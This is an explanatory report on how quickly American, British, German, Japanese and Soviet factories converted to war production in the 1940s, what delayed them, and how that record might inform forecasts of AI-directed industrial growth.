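# How fast factories converted to war production in the 1940s, what slowed them, and what that implies for AI-directed industry

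## What converting a factory involves and how its speed is measured

Industrial conversion means switching an existing factory, its workforce or its suppliers from one product to another. The best-known case is the American car industry in the Second World War. Its factories built about 3 million cars in 1941, according to the US Department of War's *During WWII, Industries Transitioned From Peacetime to Wartime Production*. They built practically none from February 1942 to October 1945, the dates *The Auto Industry Goes to War* gives for the stoppage. In those years the same companies made tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines. It is hard to say how long the switch took, because people have timed quite different things and called all of them conversion.

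AI forecasters took up this record because nobody has yet observed how fast factories could switch products if AI systems did the designing, planning and coordinating, and wartime conversion is an obvious precedent. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, imagines car factories switching to making robots much as wartime factories switched to making weapons, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with him.

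### From contract to full output

A car company converting to aircraft engines, for example, starts with a decision and a contract, which can be months apart. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that in August 1940, seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them.

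Next the company needs product drawings. In the 1940s these often came from another firm. Packard built Rolls-Royce's Merlin engine, and Ford, Buick and Chevrolet built engines designed by Pratt & Whitney. Drawings that work for a workshop may not be precise enough for an assembly line. *The Production Record* (another chapter of the same history) describes how, before 1939, skilled mechanics put American aircraft together from the floor up and adjusted the parts as they went. An assembly line needs parts that fit without adjustment, so its drawings have to specify every dimension and the error allowed in each.

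Engineers then do the process planning, which means breaking each part down into operations, ordering them, and choosing a machine, cutting tool and gauge for each. Products that look alike can differ considerably at this step. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, counted 93 operations for the connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine, against 25 for that of a Cadillac car engine. The crankshafts differed less, with 80 operations for the Allison and 62 for the Cadillac. The Allison's cylinder block had 17 pieces, while the Cadillac's was a single block.

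The company uses the process plan to draw up its orders for machine tools, the powered machines that cut or shape metal, such as lathes, milling machines and presses. It may already own some of them, but it has to wait for the rest. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of the car industry's wartime conversion, reports lead times of six to twelve months in the rearmament years. The company also needs jigs to guide tools, fixtures to hold parts and dies to stamp parts into shape. Toolmakers have to make these specifically for the product, and most can't be used for anything else.

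The company makes room for the machines by clearing out the old product or putting up a building. Workers install the machines and make trial parts, inspectors check the parts against the drawings, and engineers revise the fixtures or the process plan to correct any faults. Training continues throughout, since people can learn on whichever machines arrive early. The useful milestone is the first unit that the customer accepts, which may come some time after the plant finishes its first unit.

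The next stage, the ramp-up, runs from that first unit to the planned rate of output, and it can be long. In December 1942, about 21 months after the construction contracts were signed, the new bomber assembly plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20 per cent of capacity or less. They were not due to reach full operation until late 1943.

### The critical path

Some of these steps have to wait for others. Process planning requires drawings, and machines must arrive before they can be installed. But clearing the floor, waiting for machine tools, making jigs and hiring workers can all happen at the same time. A government can also let manufacturers start before they have a contract. On 15 August 1940, with aircraft contracts held up, the Assistant Secretary of War authorised manufacturers to buy jigs, dies, tools, fixtures and materials before signing. These cost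 more than the new buildings.

The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest possible duration of the whole project. Suppose the engine job looks like this (the months are invented, to show the arithmetic):

| Step | Can start after | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Process planning | contract and drawings | 3 |
| Clearing the floor | contract | 4 |
| Making jigs and fixtures | process planning | 6 |
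| Delivery of machine tools | process planning | 10 |
| Installation and trial runs | everything above | 3 |

The longest chain of steps is planning, machine tool delivery and installation, which takes 3 + 10 + 3 = 16 months. Speeding up a step shortens the conversion only while that step is on the longest chain. Clearing the floor in two months instead of four saves no time, because the floor would just stand empty for longer. Halving the delivery time of the machine tools saves four months rather than five, because the chain that includes the jigs then becomes the longest, at 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 months.

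Building a new aircraft-engine plant and bringing it to full operation took about 23 months, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about as long. The special machinery took as long to build as a new plant did, so already having a building saved little time. Engines were something of an exception, since the same history concludes that conversion usually took less time than new construction.

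### Three things called conversion

In the simplest sense, conversion means reusing a plant. Packard made Merlin engines in a converted Detroit factory, but the company had not been using the building, so no car production had to stop. When the military product resembled a car, as trucks and jeeps did, companies could do much of the work in existing space.

People also speak of conversion when a company lends its engineers and managers to a factory built for the new product. Ford built a new engine plant at Dearborn, and Buick and Studebaker also built new plants for their aircraft engines. These are new-build plants, even when an experienced company runs them, and their timings include the construction of the building. According to figures that Wanek quotes, in October 1941 the car companies planned to do 62 per cent of their defence work in new facilities and 38 per cent in converted ones.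 A forecaster who averages the timings of both groups will therefore include construction time in the estimate of conversion speed.

Conversion also includes suppliers that switch to making new parts while another company assembles the product. Hudson, Chrysler and Goodyear were to make sections of the B-26 bomber for the aircraft firm Martin to assemble at Omaha, and the Fisher Body division of General Motors was to do the same for North American's B-25. *The Production Record* estimates that subcontractors accounted for about 30 per cent of the airframe weight (the weight of aircraft without their engines and equipment) produced during the war. Suppliers can start converting early because each needs to master only a few parts, but no aircraft can be finished until the assembly plant is ready.

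### Three clocks

Speed has at least three measures, and a claim about "how fast Detroit converted" may rest on any of them.

The time from decision to first unit runs from a government's or company's commitment to the first accepted product. The time from first unit to planned rate is the ramp-up. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, new aircraft assembly plants took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, including 18 to produce the first acceptable model, which leaves 13 months of ramp-up. The 31 months appear to start with construction, so the total time from the decision would be longer.

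The time a conversion takes is also different from the output it loses. Changing a working aircraft plant from one type of plane to another took 28 months on average, longer than building a new engine plant, but the factory kept making the old type, in falling numbers, while it prepared for the new one.

The remaining measure of speed is the share of an industry converted by a given date, which depends heavily on what is counted. By June 1942 the car industry had converted 66 per cent of its machine tools. Wanek cites an estimate that 95.1 per cent of the industry was on defence work by July 1942. Both figures can be right, even though they are only weeks apart, because a company can be wholly engaged on defence work while a third of its old machines stand idle. Neither percentage measures how close the factories were to their planned output.

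### The annual multiplier and doubling time

For the growth of a whole industry the usual measure is the annual multiplier, *m*: one year's output divided by the previous year's. If output grows at a steady proportional rate, then after *t* months it stands at *m* to the power *t*/12 times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln *m*

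A multiplier of 2 means a doubling every 12 months, a multiplier of 4 every 6 months, and a multiplier of 10 about every 3.6 months.

American aircraft production is a good worked example because *The Production Record* lists totals for 1940 and 1944 in several units. For each unit, dividing the 1944 total by the 1940 total and taking the fourth root gives the average annual multiplier.

| What one counts | Increase, 1940 to 1944 | Average annual multiplier | Doubling time |
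|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 16-fold | 2.00 | 12.0 months |
| Engine horsepower | 27-fold | 2.28 | 10.1 months |
| Value of the product | 30-fold | 2.34 | 9.8 months |
| Weight of aircraft | 45-fold | 2.59 | 8.7 months |

Over the same period, the programme's output doubled every year by number of aircraft but every nine months by weight, mostly because planes were far larger in 1944 than in 1940. Weight is probably the better measure for questions about labour or floor space, since a four-engine bomber takes much more of both than a trainer. All of these growth rates look high because production started from a small base, with fewer than half of the roughly 13,000 aircraft built in 1940 being military.

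A multiplier of this kind also describes a flow, the number of units made in a year. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on AI and industrial growth, instead uses the time it takes the world's stock of robots to double, most recently six years. When the existing stock is large, yearly production can double several times before the stock doubles once.

### Reference-class forecasting

A planner who estimates the time a conversion will take by adding up its steps, as in the engine example, is focusing on the parts of the particular problem. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach and argued that it tends to produce estimates that are too short. A building finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each is unlikely, but if a project faces ten independent mishaps with a 5 per cent chance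 each, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky named the resulting error the planning fallacy, and noted that it often persists even when underestimates are penalised.

Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last. The forecaster picks a reference class of past cases, finds the spread of outcomes, and moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average. The less predictable the outcome, the further it should move. One can write this as

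corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where *r* runs from 0, for no predictability, to 1, for perfect predictability. If similar conversions averaged 30 months, a planner expects 12, and *r* is 0.4, the corrected estimate is about 23 months. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and had not tested it systematically.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a three-step method: identify the class, establish its probability distribution, and place the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg also retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After they made that estimate, one of them, an expert in the field,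 had recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams gave up and the others needed seven to ten years.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class gives a better estimate of the distribution but may mix cases too different to compare, while a narrow one may not cover the case at hand. "American car companies turning to aircraft engines, 1940–43" is narrow and has few members, but "all factory conversions" has many, including firms that made only a small change, such as reshaping a bracket. Any class has to include the failures. A class of famous successes would leave out the Higgins aircraft plant at New Orleans, which cost more than $23 million and produced two transport planes before the war ended. Flyvbjerg concedes that past cases cannot reveal unprecedented outcomes and that comparable cases are harder to find when the technology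 is unfamiliar. Both limits affect any use of the method for new kinds of industry.

### American mobilisation, 1939 to 1945

Wanek divides the American effort into a defence period, from the German invasion of Poland to Pearl Harbor, and a war period after it. The agencies in charge changed more than once over the two periods.

- **September to November 1939.** Germany invades Poland and President Roosevelt proclaims a limited national emergency. Congress lifts the arms embargo, and British and French orders begin to pay for new aircraft plants.
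- **May to June 1940.** Germany invades France. Roosevelt calls for 50,000 planes and revives the National Defense Advisory Commission (NDAC), a body made up mainly of business executives with little power to compel anyone.
- **August 1940.** The government sets up the Defense Plant Corporation, which pays for factories and machine tools and leases them to companies.
- **January 1941.** The Office of Production Management (OPM) replaces the NDAC. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, runs it.
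- **March 1941.** The Lend-Lease Act allows the government to supply arms to countries whose defence it considers vital.
- **Summer 1941.** OPM and a rival agency, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply (OPACS), dispute how deeply to cut car production. On 28 August Roosevelt creates the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board (SPAB) to set policy on who gets scarce materials.
- **December 1941.** Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and the United States enters the war.
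- **January 1942.** The War Production Board (WPB), under Donald Nelson, takes over from OPM with much wider powers and orders an end to car production.
- **1943.** The WPB brings in the Controlled Materials Plan, which allots fixed quantities of essential materials to the armed services for their contractors.
- **Late 1943 to early 1944.** Munitions output reaches its peak, by the dating of Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*.
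- **Summer 1944.** Officials quarrel over how soon to let factories return to civilian goods. James Byrnes, head of the Office of War Mobilization, settles the matter with a staggered start.
- **August to October 1945.** Japan surrenders. The WPB revokes most of its limits on civilian production and closes in October.

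## How long conversions took in the 1940s

In the 1940s, some American manufacturers started making an unfamiliar product within a few months, others needed three years to reach full output, and a few never reached it. Averages, such as the 31 months for a new aircraft assembly plant, hide most of this variation. The durations of the eleven cases below are only roughly comparable because they are measured from different events, such as an agreement, a construction contract or a release of funds.

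| Case | Plant | Start | Milestones | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army vehicles, car companies | Existing lines | Orders of 1940 | Deliveries of at least $99 million in 1940 and $522 million in 1941 | Little or no conversion |
| Aircraft modification, airlines | Existing workshops | Proposal, second half of 1941 | First centre, January 1942; twelve centres, July 1942 | Under 7; under 13 |
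| Tanks, Detroit Tank Arsenal (Chrysler) | New | Agreement, August 1940 | First tank, April 1941; full operation, early 1942 | 8; about 18 |
| Aircraft engines, Dearborn (Ford) | New | Agreement, September 1940 | In production by March 1942 | 18 at most |
| Bombers, Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha | New | Construction contracts, February and March 1941 | A fifth of capacity or less, December 1942; full operation due late 1943 | 21; about 32 |
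| Bombers, Willow Run (Ford) | New | Plans, winter 1940–41 | Opening, 1942; highest yearly output, 1944 | 12 to 24; 36 or more |
| Aircraft engines, Dodge Chicago (Chrysler) | New | Contract, after Pearl Harbor | Three-quarters of its machine tools in place, late 1943 | About 20 |
| B-29 bombers, Marietta (Bell) | New | Contract, after Pearl Harbor | Start of output still waiting for machine tools, 1943 | About 12 or more |
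| Jet engines, Syracuse (General Electric) | Converted turbine plant | Funds, July 1944 | At most 901 engines by August 1945 (the total for all makers) | 13 |
| Transport planes, New Orleans (Higgins) | New | After 1942 | Two planes by August 1945 | Never reached its rate |
| Cars, former Kansas City bomber plant (General Motors) | Converted | Last bomber, August 1945 | General Motors moves in, December 1945; first car, June 1946 | 3.5; 10 |

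Most of these dates come from *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, *The Production Record* and Wanek. The date of the first Detroit tank comes from TACOM (2014), the US Army's command for tanks and vehicles. Chrysler showed that tank to an audience of about 2,000, which is a less strict test than a customer's acceptance, but regular output followed. According to TIME's *Upheaval at the Arsenal*, Chrysler built the plant and finished 729 tanks within 18 months. The opening date of Willow Run comes from Correll's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (2013), and the dates for Kansas City cars come from Fredrickson and Roper's *This hastily constructed plant produced 6,608 bombers during World War II*.

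Only four of the eleven cases reused an existing plant. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* lists the Dodge and Buick engine plants in Chicago among the conversions but marks both as new construction.

### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

Companies switched fastest to products they already more or less knew how to make. Vehicles and their parts made up over 70 per cent of the car industry's munitions output in 1940 and over 56 per cent in 1941, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that this work needed little if any conversion. Airline mechanics already maintained aircraft, so when the Army needed extra guns, armour and fuel tanks fitted to finished planes, the airlines could do much of the work in their own workshops. In February 1942 Mid-Continent Airlines adapted the B-25 bombers that raided Tokyo that April.

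An existing aircraft factory saved little time unless it kept making the same plane. Companies that enlarged a plant and kept its product took 21 months on average to reach the new schedule, compared with 28 months for switching a plant to a different plane and 31 for a new assembly plant. These averages cover different groups of plants, with different planes and managers, so the gaps are only indicative. But they are consistent with the engine industry, where new and converted plants took similar amounts of time.

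The kind of product also made a difference. Fighter plants got into production sooner than bomber plants, and engine plants sooner than the experts had expected. *The Production Record* lists the main combat planes with the dates on which design began, the first production aircraft appeared and the services accepted the 500th. For the ten planes with all three dates to the month, the time from first production aircraft to 500th was:

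| Plane | First production aircraft | 500th accepted | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-40 fighter | May 1940 | November 1940 | 6 |
| P-51 fighter | August 1941 | May 1942 | 9 |
| B-24 bomber | June 1941 | June 1942 | 12 |
| P-47 fighter | December 1941 | December 1942 | 12 |
| B-29 bomber | July 1943 | July 1944 | 12 |
| P-39 fighter | September 1940 | October 1941 | 13 |
| B-25 bomber | February 1941 | April 1942 | 14 |
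| A-26 bomber | September 1943 | November 1944 | 14 |
| B-26 bomber | February 1941 | July 1942 | 17 |
| P-38 fighter | September 1940 | April 1942 | 19 |

The median is about a year, close to the 13 months of ramp-up in new assembly plants. The four-engine B-24 took no longer than the single-engine P-47. The stage before the first production aircraft varied far more, from 15 months for the P-51 to 51 months for the P-39. That stage got shorter as the emergency grew. Excluding the B-17, which had an unusual history, planes begun before 1939 took about four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th aircraft, and those begun later took about three.

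These are mostly planes that aircraft companies had designed themselves. A car company making someone else's design could skip the years of design work, but it had to learn an unfamiliar product.

In several of the slow cases, the factories were also waiting for machine tools. The Omaha bomber plant was supposed to have all of its tools by 1 January 1942 but had half. Dodge Chicago still lacked a quarter of its tools almost two years after Pearl Harbor. The airlines and the truck makers already had most of the equipment they needed. The official history also attributes delays in reaching full production to poor management and shortages of labour and materials.

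### Yearly output of tanks and aircraft

Yearly totals make it unnecessary to decide when each factory's conversion started and finished. The tank figures come from Wanek and the aircraft figures from *The Production Record*.

| Year | Tanks | Multiplier | Military aircraft | Multiplier | Aircraft weight, million pounds | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 331 | | 6,028 | | 24.6 | |
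| 1941 | 4,052 | 12.2 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 24,997 | 6.2 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 29,497 | 1.2 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | Fewer than in 1943 | Below 1 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |

The twelvefold rise in tank production in 1941 is weak evidence of what an established industry can do, because the country had almost no capacity to build tanks in 1940. The Army had 28 ready for combat that year. The 1940 production figure of 331 may also cover only July to December, since the official monthly series from which Wanek takes his totals begins in July 1940. If so, adjusting that figure to a full-year rate would make the 1941 increase closer to sixfold than twelvefold.

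The services accepted 3,807 planes in the second half of 1940. Mistaking that figure for the full-year total would make 1941 acceptances look 5.1 times as high as 1940's, instead of 3.2 times. *The Production Record* gives a slightly different full-year total for 1940, 6,086, in another table, but the difference is too small to matter.

Production of the products that were hardest to make grew fastest a year later than aircraft production as a whole. Heavy bomber production rose from 61 in 1940 to 313 in 1941, 2,576 in 1942, 9,485 in 1943 and 16,045 in 1944. The annual multipliers were 5.1, 8.2, 3.7 and 1.7, so growth peaked in 1942, when total aircraft production was already growing more slowly.

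Tank plants could have made far more tanks in 1943 than they did, so the 1.2 for that year does not mark the limit of what industry could produce. In January 1942 Roosevelt had called for 45,000 tanks, but the Army cut his goals drastically to match what it expected to need. By 1943 the 16 tank plants could make at most 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000. At full capacity for twelve months they would have made about 92,000 tanks, three times the actual total. Four of the plants closed by the end of the year.

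Production limits also played a part in the slowdown. In November 1942 more than 10,000 tanks were late because there was not enough steel track, and some of these probably counted towards the 1943 total. Shortages of nickel, copper, aluminium and rubber contributed to the Army's decision to ask for fewer tanks, so it is hard to divide the slowdown between demand and supply. The capacity figure doesn't reflect these shortages, because it measures what the plants could have made if materials had been available.

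Aircraft followed the same pattern a year later. Monthly output peaked at 9,113 planes in March 1944 and then fell as the government reduced its orders. Employment in the plants that the Army Air Forces supervised fell by more than 20 per cent during the year. The total weight of aircraft produced still grew by 45 per cent in 1944 because the factories were making larger planes.

Calendar-year totals also lag behind the current rate of output when production is rising quickly. American plants were building planes at a rate of 29,000 a year in December 1941, 65,000 in December 1942 and 105,000 in December 1943. The rate rose by a factor of 2.2 from the first December to the second and 1.6 from the second to the third, compared with 2.5 and 1.8 for the yearly totals.

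### The head-start problem

American mobilisation work began more than three years before Pearl Harbor, so counting from the attack understates how long it took. Between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, Britain and France ordered over 1,500 American planes. By the end of 1940, Britain's planned purchases had passed 14,000. Packard also began making Merlin engines for a British order, after Ford and, according to EBSCO, Chrysler had turned the work down.

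Britain and France paid for factories as well as planes. Their spending on American aircraft plants reached $72 million by June 1940 and $123 million by February 1941, and it raised American capacity for aircraft engines about fourfold. British, French and American money together expanded the floor space of aircraft, engine and propeller plants from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million at the start of 1941. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* suggests that British and French money brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year. This is a historian's judgement with no calculation behind it, but the scale of the investment makes it plausible.

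The War Department had its own earlier scheme, called educational orders. Each was a contract to produce a small quantity of a weapon that the Army expected to run short of in wartime. The company had to study the design, suggest changes to make mass production easier, and obtain what it needed to test its manufacturing methods. The department had wanted these orders since 1927, but Congress authorised them only in June 1938 and provided substantial money only in 1939.

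In the one clear success Wanek reports, the gunmaker Winchester estimated that its educational order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner. The orders did much less for the big conversions. The Army placed two for tanks, and neither significantly improved the manufacturers' readiness. The Air Corps received no money for educational orders until 1940, partly because aircraft companies objected to the government training car companies to compete with them. It eventually got $14.5 million, of which $11 million went to Ford, Chrysler and Hudson for heavy-bomber work, but not until 1941. Educational orders could teach a company how to make a product, but they did not provide the factories to mass-produce it.

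The government's own plant programme began in 1940. That June, the Army estimated that it would need output of up to 36,000 planes a year by April 1942, according to another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. By February 1941, federal money for new aircraft plants was almost ten times the private investment. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the combat-plane factories authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane. Older plants, which had expanded with foreign and American money, kept up production through 1942 while the new ones got ready. The four bomber plants in the Midwest and Texas were due to reach full operation about 32 months after their construction contracts, but only about 23 months after Pearl Harbor.

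One can put a number on the effect by asking how long the country took to reach Roosevelt's goal of 50,000 planes a year. The annual rate was 29,000 in December 1941 and 65,000 a year later. If it grew at a steady proportional rate in between, it passed 50,000 after

12 × ln(50/29) / ln(65/29) ≈ 8 months

or in about August 1942. The answer then depends on when the clock starts:

| Starting date | Months to a rate of 50,000 a year | Months to the peak in March 1944 |
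|---|---|---|
| War in Europe, September 1939 | 35 | 54 |
| Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes, May 1940 | 27 | 46 |
| Lend-Lease Act, March 1941 | 17 | 36 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 8 | 27 |

Counting from Roosevelt's call in May 1940 instead of Pearl Harbor in December 1941 adds 19 months. The earlier date is a much better comparison for an industry that has no orders, new buildings or machine tools on the way when the decision comes, though it still leaves out the earlier foreign orders.

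The argument against counting from May 1940 is that political delay and civilian production took up much of 1940 and 1941. Aircraft procurement almost stopped in the summer of 1940 while Congress debated profits and taxes, and car companies kept making cars in large numbers. The earlier date adds these delays to the time industry needed, while counting from Pearl Harbor leaves out the time spent on early preparation. A forecaster needs both figures, and an estimate of how much preparation and political delay the new case will involve.

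### Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union

Other countries show the same dependence on the starting date. *The Production Record* has yearly totals of military aircraft for four of the main powers, from which one can work out these multipliers:

| Year, compared with the year before | United States | Britain | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
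| 1942 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1943 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1944 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

American military plane output grew fastest partly because it started so low. The United States made 2,141 military planes in 1939, when Britain made 7,940 and Germany 8,295. Britain's output grew fastest in 1940, and Germany's and Japan's in 1943, when both were losing ground. None of these three countries doubled its output in a year.

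Aircraft counts understate how much British production grew. The number built each year barely rose after 1942, but the average aircraft's weight increased from about 4,300 pounds in 1941 to 8,000 in 1944 as factories shifted to heavy bombers. Multiplying the number built by average weight suggests that output rose about 2.4-fold by weight from 1941 to 1944, compared with 1.3-fold by number.

Britain had also tried to prepare its car makers. From 1936 the government paid for "shadow factories", which car companies ran alongside their own works to make aircraft and engines. The best-known slow case is Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham. Work on the site began in July 1938 under Lord Nuffield, the head of Morris Motors, and by May 1940 it had not delivered any Spitfires. The government then handed the plant to Vickers-Armstrongs, whose subsidiary Supermarine had designed the plane, and the first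 Spitfires came out in June, 23 months after work began. That was only five months longer than new American plants took, on average, to produce a first acceptable aircraft. Castle Bromwich later built more Spitfires than any other factory.

Germany's aircraft industry shifted towards single-engine fighters during the war, from 24 per cent of its output in 1941 to 65 per cent in 1944, as Allied bombing made defence more urgent. Fighters are small, so counting planes overstates how fast German output grew. Output rose by 64 per cent in number but 48 per cent in weight in 1943, and by 56 per cent in number but only 23 per cent in weight in 1944. In Japan, fighters rose from 21 per cent of production in 1941 to almost half in 1944. These figures cover whole industries, so they can't show how long any one factory took to convert.

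After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government moved more than 1,500 plants east by rail. In the autumn it moved the Kharkov works that made the T-34 tank to a railway-wagon factory at Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. By December the Kharkov workers were assembling tanks there, at first from parts they had brought with them. The wagon factory converted very quickly, but it received the tank's designers, many of the trained workers and much of the machinery all at once. An American car company taking on a tank or an aircraft engine had to gather most of these itself.

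### The return to civilian production

Before they converted, companies were already worried about changing back to civilian products. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, was reluctant to take on war work partly because he feared that this reconversion would be expensive, according to EBSCO.

Planning for the return to civilian production began more than a year before the war ended. In July 1944 the War Production Board agreed to lift its limits on the use of aluminium and magnesium, and to let companies build and test post-war models and retool for civilian work. Its regional directors could also authorise small amounts of consumer production. The armed services objected that the change was premature while major offensives were under way. Paul McNutt, who ran the War Manpower Commission, feared that new civilian jobs would keep workers away from regions that were still short of labour.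 Correll adds that large companies also opposed an early start, because they had more war work than smaller firms and did not want competitors to return to the civilian market first.

The staggered start that James Byrnes arranged that summer ended after the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944, when the armed services raised their orders again and the board suspended reconversion. The board began to relax its controls once Germany was close to collapse.

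Correll dates the return of car production to July 1945, a month before the fighting with Japan ended. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* dates the end of the stoppage to October, so output in the first months was probably very small. Car makers had a head start here too. The restart seems immediate if measured from Japan's surrender, but it came two months after Germany's surrender and a year after the board first allowed retooling. Some simpler goods, such as toasters and electric irons, were back on sale by the end of the year.

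The bomber plant at Kansas City needed more conversion work, since it had never made cars. According to Fredrickson and Roper, it stopped making B-25s on 17 August 1945. General Motors moved in on 1 December, and the first car came off the line in June 1946, about ten months after bomber production ended. The physical work probably required less time than that, since about three and a half months passed before General Motors moved in, and the company had a strike from November 1945 to March 1946.

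Labour was not scarce, since employment at the main aircraft contractors fell from about 1.23 million in July 1945 to 500,000 in August. General Motors also had car designs, suppliers and managers who had made cars for decades, whereas it had no equivalents for bombers in 1941. Even with those advantages and a large, modern, empty building, it took six months after moving in to finish one car.

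## Why retooling started late

When Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, car sales were recovering strongly, and the car companies went on making cars for another 20 months. They used some of that time for work that conversion required anyway, such as planning production and ordering machines. But months also passed while companies weighed military contracts against car sales and officials argued over how many cars to allow.

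### Why the companies preferred cars

Car sales rose from 2 million in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941, according to figures Wanek takes from Charles Hyde's history of the wartime industry. A company that cut its output in that market could lose more than a year's profit. Executives also feared losing civilian customers, as EBSCO notes, since a buyer who could not get a Packard could go to another maker.

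That fear was weaker if every company cut back together. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946) record that in July 1941 General Electric was willing to convert its refrigerator factories to defence work if other refrigerator makers did the same. But competitors who agreed among themselves to restrict output risked antitrust prosecution. In April 1941 the Attorney General promised not to prosecute companies for joint action that his department had approved. He let industry committees advise the government, but they could not set policy or force a member to comply.

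Military demand looked doubtful by comparison. The United States was not at war, and nobody knew how long the orders would last. Wanek reports that car makers considered defence contracts much riskier than their ordinary business, because they would have to pay for machine tools, training and factories that would be of little use for making cars after the war. If military orders lasted only two years, a manufacturer would have to recover the cost of a machine built to last ten years five times as fast.

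### How the government took on the risk

One remedy was a tax concession. The Revenue Act of 1940 let companies write off a new defence plant at 20 per cent a year instead of 5 per cent, according to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*, so they could deduct the whole cost in five years rather than twenty. As late as January 1942, however, officials heard that delays in issuing one of the required tax certificates were slowing the expansion of plants. The government also paid for many plants outright.

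The other remedy was the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The government repaid the company's allowable costs, whatever they turned out to be, and added a fee set in advance. This contract suited products that a company had never made, because neither side could estimate their cost well. The table shows the company's profit under three kinds of contract for a job with an expected cost of $100 million (the figures are invented).

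| Actual cost | Fixed price of $106 million | Cost plus a fixed fee of $6 million | Cost plus 6 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $26 million | $6 million | $4.8 million |
| $100 million | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| $130 million | Loss of $24 million | $6 million | $7.8 million |

The fixed fee protects the company from a loss but gives it little reason to economise. A percentage fee is worse, because the company earns more by spending more. The law of July 1940 that allowed the War Department to negotiate contracts permitted fixed fees and prohibited percentage fees. EBSCO, however, describes the wartime contracts as paying a percentage of cost and blames them for excessive waste.

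Fixed-fee contracts also created administrative work. In July 1941 William Knudsen, the head of the Office of Production Management (OPM), found that some aircraft plants with both fixed-fee and fixed-price orders were keeping two stock rooms and two inventories to satisfy the accountants. By December the War Department was trying to avoid fixed-fee contracts when it built plants. It preferred to hire a firm to manage the project and subcontract standard jobs, such as roads and plumbing, at agreed prices.

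Fixed-price contracts had the opposite problem. If costs fell as a company learned to make the product, the company could earn far more than anyone had intended, as in the top row of the table. From April 1942 the law allowed the armed services to renegotiate contracts and recover profits they considered excessive. Renegotiation came too late to affect companies' hesitation in 1940 and 1941. By itself, it made war work less attractive because it limited gains without covering losses.

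None of these arrangements compensated a company for lost car sales. *Defense* (1941), the Office for Emergency Management's weekly bulletin, reported that the industry had accepted about $2 billion of defence contracts by July 1941. That was almost two-thirds of the wholesale value of its 1940 output. But companies had taken on this work alongside their cars, and car production in the preceding months had been running about 20 per cent above the previous year's level.

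### Why officials did not compel them

The War Department's pre-war plans relied on civilian factories for 90 per cent of munitions, as Wanek reports from the War Production Board's official history and Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation*. The plans proposed a single powerful agency to direct the economy, but their timetable began with a declaration of war, and they made no provision for large-scale industrial conversion in peacetime. Roosevelt rejected the last version in 1939 because he was unwilling to give such an agency control of the economy or to face the political consequences of doing so before a war.

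The agencies he did create had to negotiate. In October 1940, the National Defense Advisory Commission received the power to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. But the Army and Navy kept control of the most important parts of this priority system, and the commission never used its power to impose controls on private industry. Wanek draws here on the historian Paul Koistinen, who blames the armed services for much of the weak coordination.

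OPM replaced the commission in January 1941. On paper, it had authority to take "all lawful action necessary" to mobilise industry, but Roosevelt did not give it power to allocate materials to private industry for another eight months. It also had little control over what the services bought. At first it insisted on clearing every contract above $50,000, but this was so cumbersome that it raised the threshold to $1 million.

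Weak legal powers explain at most part of the delay. Roosevelt's order creating OPM gave it his powers under a 1940 law to place compulsory orders with manufacturers. In August 1941 OPM adopted a regulation requiring contractors to accept defence orders. Forcing a company to accept an order was different from forbidding it to make cars, but the government had more power over manufacturers than its polite negotiations suggest.

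Officials hesitated partly because they feared unemployment. If car production fell before the military work was ready, workers would lose their wages and might leave Detroit, taking skills that the arms factories would soon need. By September 1941, OPM's council was discussing unemployment in the Detroit region caused by diverting materials to defence.

The Office of Production Management (OPM) also did not know how much the military needed. In April 1941 Knudsen asked the services to review their programmes and tell OPM what they would require. In July his colleagues still complained that they could not get reliable estimates for aluminium and magnesium. On 19 December, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Knudsen again stressed the need for a schedule of requirements. Without one, OPM could not tell a car company which products to prepare for or how much of its capacity to set aside.

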